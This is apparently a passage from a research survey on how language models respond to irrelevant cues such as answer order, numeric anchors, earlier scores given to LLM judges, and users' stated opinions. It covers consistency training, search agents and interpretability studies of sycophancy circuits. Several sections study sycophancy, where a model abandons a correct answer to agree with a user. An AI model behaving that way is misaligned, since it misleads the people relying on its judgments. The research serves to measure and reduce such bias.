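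Across the other six kinds of change, consistency scores still differ, averaging about 0.91 for objective questions and 0.86 for belief-style ones. That fits the idea that answers are less stable when facts do not settle the question. But a model can be confident about a question of values, and Kamal and colleagues did not measure confidence. The scores also do not measure whether answers shifted toward a particular option, so some of the instability could be random, as with the small models in Ku's law-test study.

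### What would favour trained insensitivity

A better test would measure the margin and the cue shift in log-odds on each question. For position bias, researchers can do this by asking a two-option question in both orders and recording the log-odds of whichever option comes first. If the model prefers X to Y, then

- with X first, log-odds of the first option = margin + position shift
- with Y first, log-odds of the first option = −margin + position shift

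The margin is half the difference between the two log-odds of choosing the first option, and the position shift is half their sum. For example, log-odds of 1.2 with X first and −0.4 with Y first give a margin of 0.8 and a shift of 0.4 towards the first position. *The Format is the Filter*, a 2026 study of language models as judges, applies the same calculation to verdicts on a five-step scale. The calculation assumes that the margin and the position shift add up, which may not hold for every question.

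Comparing the two quantities over many questions would show which explanation fits:

| Size of the cue shift | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar at all margins | Large margins protect the answer, but the cue keeps its strength |
| Large at small margins and smaller at large ones | Confidence also weakens the cue |
| Near zero even at small margins | Trained insensitivity |

The evidence for trained insensitivity would be clearest if cues barely moved a tuned model's log-odds on questions where it is almost undecided, but clearly shifted its base model's log-odds on questions with similarly small margins. Sharpening could not produce this result, because it makes cue shifts larger. Better knowledge would not produce it either, because the comparison includes only questions where the tuned model has little preference.

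The anchoring results so far point the other way, because the tuned models had larger cue shifts on average than their base versions. For position bias, the small effects in the nuclear scenarios described earlier are more promising, since those scenarios have no agreed right answer. But a model with a firm preference for one response would also spread its choices evenly across positions once the options were shuffled. Only the margins on those scenarios could show whether the models were nearly undecided and still ignored the order.

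## How resistance fares with unfamiliar cues and with relevant information

Researchers can study trained insensitivity directly by teaching a model to ignore one cue, then testing it on cues and tasks that the training did not include. This resistance should fade as the cues and tasks become less similar to those in training.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It works as follows:

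1. Give the model a question without a cue and save its response.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, such as a user's remark that the answer could be B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the prompt that contains the cue.

The training target is the model's own earlier response, whether right or wrong, so no correct answers are needed. The training therefore adds no facts about the questions, and better knowledge is unlikely to explain any resistance it produces.

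Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. The only cue in training was a user's suggested answer, which they paraphrased in 64 ways and placed at different points in the prompt. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on its own responses to prompts without cues.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each version gave a wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two responses, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

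| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Distracting fact | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer already in the model's turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
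| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Consistency training reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effects of the other eight cues by 37% on average. The control reduced them by 28% and 12%, so some of the improvement came from further training on the model's own answers.

The model had clearly learned more than to ignore one sentence. Varied wording in training helped, since training on a single wording of the suggestion reduced the effect of other cues by only 20% on average. But a cue's similarity to the trained one poorly predicted how much influence it lost. The effect of a wrong answer in the model's own turn fell by only about a quarter, even though it names an option as a user's suggestion does, while the effect of "Are you sure?", which names no option, fell by two thirds.

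Training did not reduce position bias beyond the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. The result fits trained insensitivity better than stable credences, since a firmer judgment of which response is better should not have changed with their order. The evidence is limited, though, because comparing two responses differs from answering the exam-style questions used in training.

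### Newer methods and new positions for the cue

Later methods apply the same idea inside the model. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep their internal states similar with and without the cue. One version, which matches attention (how much each token draws on earlier ones), left 1.9% of the original bias on a held-out test of sycophancy, averaged over five models. Another version, which matches the states of the feed-forward layers, left 19%. Both did substantially better than the original method.

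"Held-out" test data can contain new questions or new kinds of cue, but only new kinds of cue test whether resistance transfers. Gupta and colleagues, in their study of consistency training, urge researchers to say which they mean. Gautam and colleagues report one case of wide transfer, in which training a model with the original method on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) also made it less sycophantic. The model may have learned to discount many kinds of text wrapped around a request.

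Gupta and colleagues compared four methods on the same data, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the original method, attention matching, activation matching, and a reinforcement-learning method called rate matching, which rewards the model for giving the cued letter about as often with the cue as without it. The training cue was again a suggested answer, but this time it always came before the question.

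All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but the effect was weaker for five other types of cue. With the original method, Llama followed those other cues almost exactly as often as before. Rate matching transferred best, but in Gemma much of its advantage came from a bias towards the label D. After training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions that contained no cue, and a model that favours D will seldom follow a cue that points to B. This bias made Gemma look resistant to cues, as repeating one letter may have done for the base models.

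Gupta and colleagues also moved the cue to other positions in the prompt. When the cue came first, as in training, every method removed 80–100% of cue-following on their test questions. When it came after the options, matching activations or attention removed only 14–28%. Later cues might be stronger, so they also compared cues that the original model had followed at similar rates in both positions. Matching Llama's activations still removed 82% of cue-following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after. Rate matching in Llama depended much less on the cue's position.

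Resistance mostly disappeared when the cue moved, even though its wording and strength and the model's knowledge of the question stayed about the same. This is the clearest sign so far of trained insensitivity. Training with the cue in several places partly fixed the problem, but in Llama it halved the benefit when the cue came first.

These experiments show how a model behaves once it has learned to ignore a cue. They do not establish that ordinary post-training has the same effect, because few developers deliberately pair prompts in this way. The method also does not always reduce bias. Gupta and colleagues cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

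### Writing questions instead of answering them

A new task can reveal a preference that a familiar test no longer detects. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* had ten models write four-option questions and mark the right answer. Each model wrote about 1,000 questions on five school subjects and 480 on BBC news articles. The table shows how unevenly the right answers were spread across the four positions, measured as the standard deviation of each position's share of right answers divided by 0.25. This is 0 for an even spread and 1.73 if every right answer is in the same position.

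| Model | School subjects | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models, spread its answers most evenly, and Qwen3-30B placed its answers less evenly than Qwen3-4B on both tasks. Thinking made Qwen3-30B place its answers more evenly, but DeepSeek-R1 placed them much less evenly than DeepSeek-V3 on the news articles. Almost every model rarely put the right answer at D.

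When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters from questions that GPT-3.5-turbo had to answer, most of its bias disappeared. But when models *write* questions without letters, some put the right answer first more often. The share of questions with the right answer first rose from 20% to 42% for Qwen3-30B and from 29% to 55% for DeepSeek-R1, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This bias differs from the one in multiple-choice tests. The prompt contains no options, so there is no cue to resist, and putting the right answer at B does not make a question wrong. The models spread the right answers unevenly, but they had not been instructed to balance them. When they were, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 came close to an even spread on the news articles, while smaller models still had difficulty. The results therefore do not contradict the finding that some large models answer shuffled questions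 consistently. But if someone builds a test from such questions without shuffling the options, a model that prefers the same positions would score too well.

### Judges that see an earlier score

Many developers use language models to grade other models' work, and the grader's prompt may include a score from an earlier round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether such scores affect the new grade. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts, including summaries and pieces of creative writing, from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from the range below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

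| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |

Scores dropped by a statistically detectable amount in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Among the Llama models, the smallest was affected most, but the 8B model did slightly better than the 70B model. The largest drops were in two leading commercial models, so capability did not protect against this cue.

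Confidence did not always protect against the influence of an earlier score either. On one piece of creative writing, chosen because the effect was strong, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.926 and the digit 4 a probability of 0.074 when it saw no earlier score. With an earlier score, the probability of 4 rose to 1.000 after rounding. The log-odds went from favouring 5 by about 2.5 to favouring 4 by more than 7, a shift of about 10, which would have overturned even an initial margin several times as large.

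It is less clear that this is anchoring. In that example, GPT-4.1 responded almost identically to earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9, although a more distant anchor should have a larger effect. The model may have responded to the fact that someone had already rejected the text. For a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores removed that relationship but not the overall drop, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

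An earlier grade also differs from a slot machine result because it is usually evidence. Nobody told the judges that the scores were random, and a text that another reviewer has rejected is more likely to have faults. Marking it down is reasonable for someone who wants the best estimate of its quality, but it is a mistake in a system that needs independent grades, because one early error can affect every later round.

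Kapetanovic and colleagues found such errors in a company's system for checking marketing messages. When GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an earlier model had classified wrongly, it corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the earlier label and 11.3% when it saw the label. On another 219 messages, a wrong label in the prompt lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning to disregard earlier evaluations prevented this drop. But every label in these tests was wrong, so ignoring them could only help, and the tests cannot show whether the warned model would also have ignored a correct label.

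### Order effects in search agents

A search agent is a model that enters its own search queries and chooses which results to open. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about invented people and events so that models could not answer from memory. One question is who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. Three documents support the right name and two support a wrong one.

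The first page of results always contained one document for each name and one unrelated document, and the researchers swapped the order of the two relevant documents. The agent could make three calls in total, each to search or to open a document. In a comparison condition, the model could not search but received the full text of all five relevant documents, with a document for either the right or the wrong name first. The table shows how much more often the model named the wrong person when a document for the wrong name came first.

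| Model | Searching (points) | All documents supplied (points) | No choice when searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
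| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |

Because some responses are missing, even the direction of the effect on Fable 5 is uncertain. The other nine models were clearly affected when they searched, but only Qwen3-Next was clearly affected when it had all the documents. The effect on GLM-5 when it searched was small partly because it tended not to choose.

Xiao and Yu warn that the two conditions are not equally difficult. An agent that searches once and opens both relevant documents has one source for each name, so its margin may be close to zero. A model given all five documents has three that support the right name. Some models also almost never named the wrong person when given all five documents. GLM-5 never did in either order, and GPT-5.6 Luna did in at most 2 of 200 cases. With so few wrong answers, an order effect on them could not appear. The results therefore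 fit the margin account, in which order matters most when the evidence is close to balanced, but they do not show that searching itself creates the bias.

In some models, the order of the documents affected which ones the agent read. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 did not open the document for the right name in 142 of 200 runs, and it gave the wrong name in 43% of those. In the 58 runs where it opened that document, it never gave the wrong name. This failure to gather evidence may come from a sensible habit, since search engines usually put better results first. It differs too much from a preference for option A to count as the same bias.

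MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved more like models with ordinary position bias. They opened the right document in over 90% of runs, but still gave the wrong name in 66% and 69% of those runs, respectively.

### Whether resistant models still use good information

A model can pass all of these tests by ignoring everything added to its prompt. Testing for that requires cues that are sometimes right.

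Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training reduces the influence of right and wrong cues about equally. They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue and had the user suggest either the right option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less often. Across the four methods, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

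The training data partly explain this result. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were correct, slightly fewer than random guesses among four options would achieve, so ignoring such a user is the right policy. The right and wrong suggestions also had the same wording, so a model could tell them apart only by checking them against what it already knew.

Changing the training targets did not solve the problem. In one variant, Gupta and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when the model should follow the suggestion. In another, they shifted the target answers towards the suggested option, as if the user were right a certain share of the time. Both variants preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also more of the influence of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising result in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to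 reward right answers while the cue was right half the time. Those models maintained their performance when the cue was right.

Search agents have a better chance of being selective because they can check a suggestion. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user add "I believe the answer is [name]" and ask the agent to check. A wrong name lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. A correct name raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and the gain was clear in seven of the nine models with usable data. At least one of those three Claude models therefore benefited from correct names without measurable harm from wrong ones.

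Luna lost the most from wrong names and gained the most from right ones. Suggesting a wrong name raised the share of its queries containing that name from 14% to 79% and lowered the share of runs in which it came across any evidence against the name from 76% to 20.5%. Telling Luna to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis restored 30 points of accuracy.

### The same number from two sources

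The experiments with suggestions vary whether the cue is right, but not how trustworthy its source is. Jhang's comparison of a random-number generator with a reliable reference does vary the source. The anchors are the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. For each source, the log anchoring index is

index = ln (estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln (high anchor ÷ low anchor)

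The index uses logarithms, so it depends on ratios, and a question about a few hundred counts the same as one about millions. Source selectivity is the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random source.

Suppose the true value is 300, so the anchors are 200 and 450. The table shows four hypothetical models. Without help, one would answer 300 and the other three would guess 500.

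| Model | Estimates after random 200 / 450 | Estimates after reliable 200 / 450 | Index, random / reliable | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 300 / 300 | 300 / 300 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Ignores every number | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Repeats every number | 200 / 450 | 200 / 450 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Uses only the reliable source | 500 / 500 | 200 / 450 | 0 / 1 | 1 |

The model that ignores every number has a perfect score for resisting random anchors, but its estimate is too high by a factor of 1.67. Following the reference would have reduced the error to a factor of 1.5, even though the reference is wrong. The model that already gives the right answer has the same indices, but it loses no accuracy by ignoring the reference. Selectivity therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy and the model's estimate without an anchor.

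Following a reliable source is no error, because a reasonable estimate combines the source with what one already believes. If a model gives the source a weight w between 0 and 1, then

ln (estimate) = w × ln (source's figure) + (1 − w) × ln (own estimate)

Subtracting the low-anchor version of this equation from the high-anchor version removes the model's own estimate, and the index comes out equal to w. In the standard case, with independent and normally distributed errors on the log scale, the best weight is

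w = own variance ÷ (own variance + source's variance)

If a source's figure has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best weight to give it is 0.96 when the model's own estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.20 when the model's standard deviation is 0.05. A randomly generated number should get a weight of 0 in both cases. An index near 1 can therefore be correct when the source is reliable but a serious bias when the number is random.

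Jhang's results for random numbers vary widely between models. Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95 when it gave a single estimate, so it almost repeated the number. Even if it adopted the reliable figure completely, its selectivity would be only about 0.05. Asking for five weighted estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices when they gave single estimates. The models responded differently to the change of source.

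A model may have a small index on these questions because it already knows the answers, so a small index does not show that it recognized the number as random. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the true values that Jhang ran no confirmatory anchoring tests on those two models. Knowledge may also explain the low index for gpt-oss-120b, since it nearly repeated the anchors when Bose asked it about invented quantities.

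## What scale and post-training change in the model's computation

When a model resists a cue, researchers often cannot tell from its answers alone whether it has a stable credence or was trained to be insensitive to the cue. With open models, they can also read and change the internal activations, but they have mostly done this in models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, on questions with single-token answers such as "B" or "True". The results may not hold for the largest models or for longer answers.

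### Probes, patching and circuits

Each layer of a language model computes a list of activations, called the *state*, for every token in the prompt. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads across 32 layers. The model produces its answer from the state at the last token, so an opinion earlier in the prompt can affect the answer only if heads carry information about it to that token.

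A *linear probe* reads a property from a state. Researchers can build one for truth the way Gupta and colleagues built their bias directions, by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. The probe then classifies a new statement by how far its state lies along that direction. An accurate probe shows that the states contain information about truth, but the model may not use it.

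*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses it. A researcher runs the model on a prompt without the cue and saves its states, then runs it with the cue and swaps in one of the saved states, or the saved output of one head. The effect is the share of the cue shift that the swap undoes:

recovery = (log-odds after the swap − log-odds with the cue) ÷ (log-odds without the cue − log-odds with the cue)

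If an opinion lowers the log-odds of the right answer from 2 to −1 and swapping one head raises them to −0.7, that head's recovery is 0.1.

*Circuit localization* extends this to the connections between components. Researchers rank every connection by a gradient-based estimate of its contribution to the cue shift. They then set the top few percent to their values from the run without the cue, leave everything else as it was in the run with the cue, and recalculate the recovery. If a small set of connections recovers most of the shift, they call it a circuit for that behaviour.

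### Truth directions before and after post-training

If post-training made a model's credences firmer, it might change how the model represents truth. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on simple statements such as "The city of New York is in the United States". The truth directions in each model's base and tuned versions were very similar.

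They also trained a probe on the base model's states for five topics and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the probe's accuracy on three versions of Llama: the base model, Tülu 3 after instruction tuning only, and Meta's released assistant.

| Topic | Base | Tülu 3, instruction-tuned | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translation | 97.2% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
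| Inventors | 92.7% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 77.7% | 80.9% |

A probe trained on the tuned model was never more than 2.3 points better than one trained on the base model. Adding the base model's truth direction to a tuned model's states also switched its answers between "true" and "false" about as well as adding the tuned model's own direction.

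Post-training therefore seems to preserve the base model's representation of truth. This does not settle whether post-training makes credences firmer, because a direction shows which states count as true, not how strongly the model's information supports them. The accuracy figures only weakly suggest that it does. In Meta's assistant, the states for true and false statements about cities were much easier to tell apart along the base model's direction, but accuracy on the other five topics changed by only −0.7 to +3.8 points.

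Later studies largely agree that such directions survive. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to play a persona left the truth direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity of about 0.97). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for a safety-related property kept working on tuned and distilled models even though the direction had rotated.

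Sycophantic answers are an exception. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and matched them with cases in which it kept its answer. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell almost as much for the larger model (to 0.62) as for the smaller one (to 0.59).

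Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the model represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. Alternatively, the tuned model's credence may follow the user's opinion more often, which would leave little difference for the probe to detect. Under either explanation, a stable truth direction for plain facts does not show that the model's credences stay the same when a user disagrees.

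Dies and colleagues found no consistent link between stability and model size, but they did find that different models tended to have the same fragile beliefs. After they adjusted for each belief's probability, stability scores correlated positively in 99% of comparisons between models, although the median correlations were only 0.23 to 0.31. They note that the statements or the probing method could also produce this agreement.

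A truth probe's results also depend on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic statement transferred poorly to factual statements, but its AUROC reached 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) confirmed Herrmann and Levinstein's finding that probes have trouble with negated statements. It also found a problem with text from a different collection, though a change of register did little harm. Even an accurate probe may therefore not measure what a model believes.

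### Entropy neurons and confidence

Du and colleagues conclude that a small set of *entropy neurons* cannot explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence. These neurons, in the last layer, scale the scores of all tokens up or down with little effect on their order, much as sharpening does. For each model, Du and colleagues selected ten neurons with large output weights but little direct effect on which token ranks highest. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same ones, with similar weights.

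This comparison covers the neurons' weights but not their activity. The same neuron could fire more strongly after post-training because earlier layers have changed. So the result is good evidence that post-training does not create a new set of entropy neurons, but weaker evidence that the existing ones play no part.

Some of the change in confidence comes from reinforcement learning (RL). *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities for the first token of a response became steadily more concentrated during RL. This could be a sharpening of the output distribution rather than a sign of firmer credences.

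### How the answer uses what the model represents

Post-training can also change a model's answers by changing how it uses information it already has. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. One test used negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and their answers improved after post-training.

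Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and tuned versions of four models to find where the improvement came from. From the middle layers on, swapping the states at the tokens after the statement transferred the improvement. In earlier layers, the states at the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one model. Tuning therefore mostly changed how the models process the statement at later tokens.

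If post-training helps a model use what it already represents, its margin grows and its answer becomes harder to flip, although it has learned nothing new about the question. This matters for the stable-credence explanation because a firmer credence would produce the same behavior.

Post-training can also make this reading worse. When Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, tuned models separated the two less well than their base models in 14 of 18 comparisons with identical prompts. For Gemma 3 12B on textbook summaries, the reported scores correspond to a fall in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.68. Sharpening cannot explain this fall because it doesn't change how a model ranks the texts.

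The same study tested an informative cue. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others that 80% did. The correct shift in log-odds between the two is

ln (0.8 ÷ 0.2) − ln (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

Base models shifted less than this, and most tuned models shifted more. Post-training therefore increased the influence of a fact stated in the prompt, usually by too much. Sharpening could explain some of that increase.

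Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled as written by people or AI. The extra examples improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook texts but reversed its ranking of short chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little. A small amount of training data can therefore determine how a model uses a property it already represents when it answers. Training could similarly make a model insensitive to a cue by rerouting the cue rather than erasing it, in the terms of Li, Zheng and colleagues.

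### Heads that carry an opinion

The clearest attempt to separate the cue from the answer is by Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They used MMLU science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion. Each question appeared in three forms:

- *plain*, with no opinion
- *with an opinion*, such as "I believe the answer is (B)"
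- *with swapped labels*, where the right answer and a wrong one exchange letters and there is no opinion

The answer letter changes both when the labels are swapped and when the prompt includes an opinion, but with swapped labels it changes because the model still finds the right content. Attention heads that matter in both cases probably retrieve the answer, while those that matter only when there is an opinion probably carry information about that opinion.

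In Meta's tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the last token's state around layer 12, while retrieval began at layer 17. Replacing the outputs of four early attention heads with their outputs from the plain prompt cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Of the ten strongest opinion heads, eight were also among the strongest when the questions had no lettered options, and eight were when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. Only four of the ten were among the strongest heads for "Are you sure?". This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that different cues have different directions inside a model.

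Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the base model, with slightly reworded prompts for both versions. The table compares the average recovery from swapping each of the ten strongest heads.

| Heads | Base | Tuned | Shared among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, carrying the opinion | 0.051 | 0.116 | 7 |
| Late, retrieving the answer | about 0.12 | about 0.12 | 9 |

The base model already has both groups of heads. Post-training left retrieval almost unchanged but more than doubled the average effect of the opinion heads.

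The ten opinion heads in this comparison were chosen because they are the strongest in the tuned model, which exaggerates the increase. Selection doesn't explain all of it, though. Across all early heads, the tuned effects rise by 1.33 for each unit of the base effects, with a correlation of 0.68. Dividing 1.33 by 0.68 gives the ratio of the tuned spread to the base spread, which shows that the spread of the effects roughly doubled.

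Sharpening cannot explain the doubling in recovery, because recovery is a ratio of log-odds, which sharpening leaves unchanged. Higher recovery means that these heads account for a larger share of the opinion's total cue shift, but the total may not have grown. Yao and colleagues found that the extra shift from an opinion barely changed between the base and released versions of Llama. Both results could be right if post-training concentrated a similar total effect in fewer heads.

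The result suggests that post-training changes the pathway for the cue more than the retrieval of the answer. Here it strengthens that pathway, which is the opposite of trained insensitivity to the cue. But Chen and colleagues compared only one base model with its tuned version, and only on questions that both models first answered correctly and then got wrong because of the opinion. This excludes questions that the model learned to answer in post-training and questions on which either model resisted the opinion.

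*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another task, where instruction tuning amplified heads that already existed in the base model. Intervening on these heads had about the same relative effect before and after tuning, so sharpening might account for the amplification.

### Pathways for irrelevant numbers

The most detailed comparison for anchoring is the circuit study by Owusu and colleagues. Their control prompts replace the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so a difference in prompt length cannot cause the shift. They also average the behavioural results over 20 orders of the nine options to reduce the effect of letters and positions.

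The shift in log-odds roughly triples from base to tuned Qwen, as the earlier table of cue shifts showed. The shift in the average estimate, weighted by the model's probabilities, differs less between the two models. The next table gives this shift as a percentage of the range of candidate answers, and the number of questions, out of 100, on which the estimate moved towards the anchor.

| Model | Change in estimate, low / high anchor | Questions that moved towards the anchor, low / high |
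|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −3.5% / +4.2% | 98 / 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | −6.3% / +2.3% | 92 / 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2% / +13.4% | 98 / 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −14.1% / +20.2% | 75 / 82 |

In Qwen, the change in the estimate grew by only 26% for low anchors and 51% for high ones. In Llama, the change for high anchors nearly halved, even though the shift in log-odds became more than four times as large. Sharpening is a likely reason for this mismatch, because when a model is nearly certain, its estimate moves little even if the log-odds shift a lot.

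The tuned models also moved towards the anchor on fewer questions, so part of their larger shift in log-odds may come from a minority of strongly affected questions. The log-odds measure is also limited because it compares the anchor with the *correct* answer, which the model does not always favour.

The number of options also affects how much anchoring appears. In tuned Qwen, low anchors lowered the estimate and high anchors raised it on 66% of the questions when there were nine options, but both effects appeared on only 2% when there were two. A two-option test could therefore miss most of the anchoring in this model.

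Owusu and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections and measured how much of the shift this circuit recovered. A score of 1 means the circuit recovers the whole shift, and a score above 1 means it overshoots. Random sets of connections scored about 0. The researchers also tested circuits from the opposite anchor and from the other version of the model.

| Anchor and model tested | Own circuit | Opposite anchor's circuit | Other version's circuit |
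|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Qwen base | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Low, Qwen tuned | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Low, Llama base | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Low, Llama tuned | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| High, Qwen base | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| High, Qwen tuned | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| High, Llama base | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| High, Llama tuned | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Owusu and colleagues conclude that circuits transfer well between low and high anchors but less reliably between base and tuned versions. This difference is clear for low anchors in the base models, but for high anchors, circuits from the other version did about as well as circuits from the opposite anchor. Some of the tuned models' results are also erratic. For example, for low anchors in tuned Llama, the high-anchor circuit recovered twice as much as the model's own low-anchor circuit.

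Low- and high-anchor circuits share 66–71% of their connections, and base and tuned circuits share a similar 64–66%. Post-training therefore seems to adjust a pathway that the base model already has, as Chen and colleagues found for opinions. But an anchoring circuit includes everything between the number and the answer, so we can't tell from these results whether post-training changed the weight of the cue or the support for the answer. A control like the swapped labels could help separate the two.

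### Combinations of words

Many more models appear in the work of Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which covers 50 open models from six families, including models with as many as 72 billion parameters. They break a model's score for the right answer into *interactions*, the effects that words have only in combination. In "He is a green hand", for example, the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. The interaction between two words is

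interaction = score with both words − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

The score is the log-odds of the right answer, and a neutral token replaces each missing word. If the scores were 2.0 with both words, 0.3 with only "green", 0.5 with only "hand" and 0.1 with neither, the interaction would be 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.3. Larger combinations work the same way, and the effects of all combinations add up to the model's full score.

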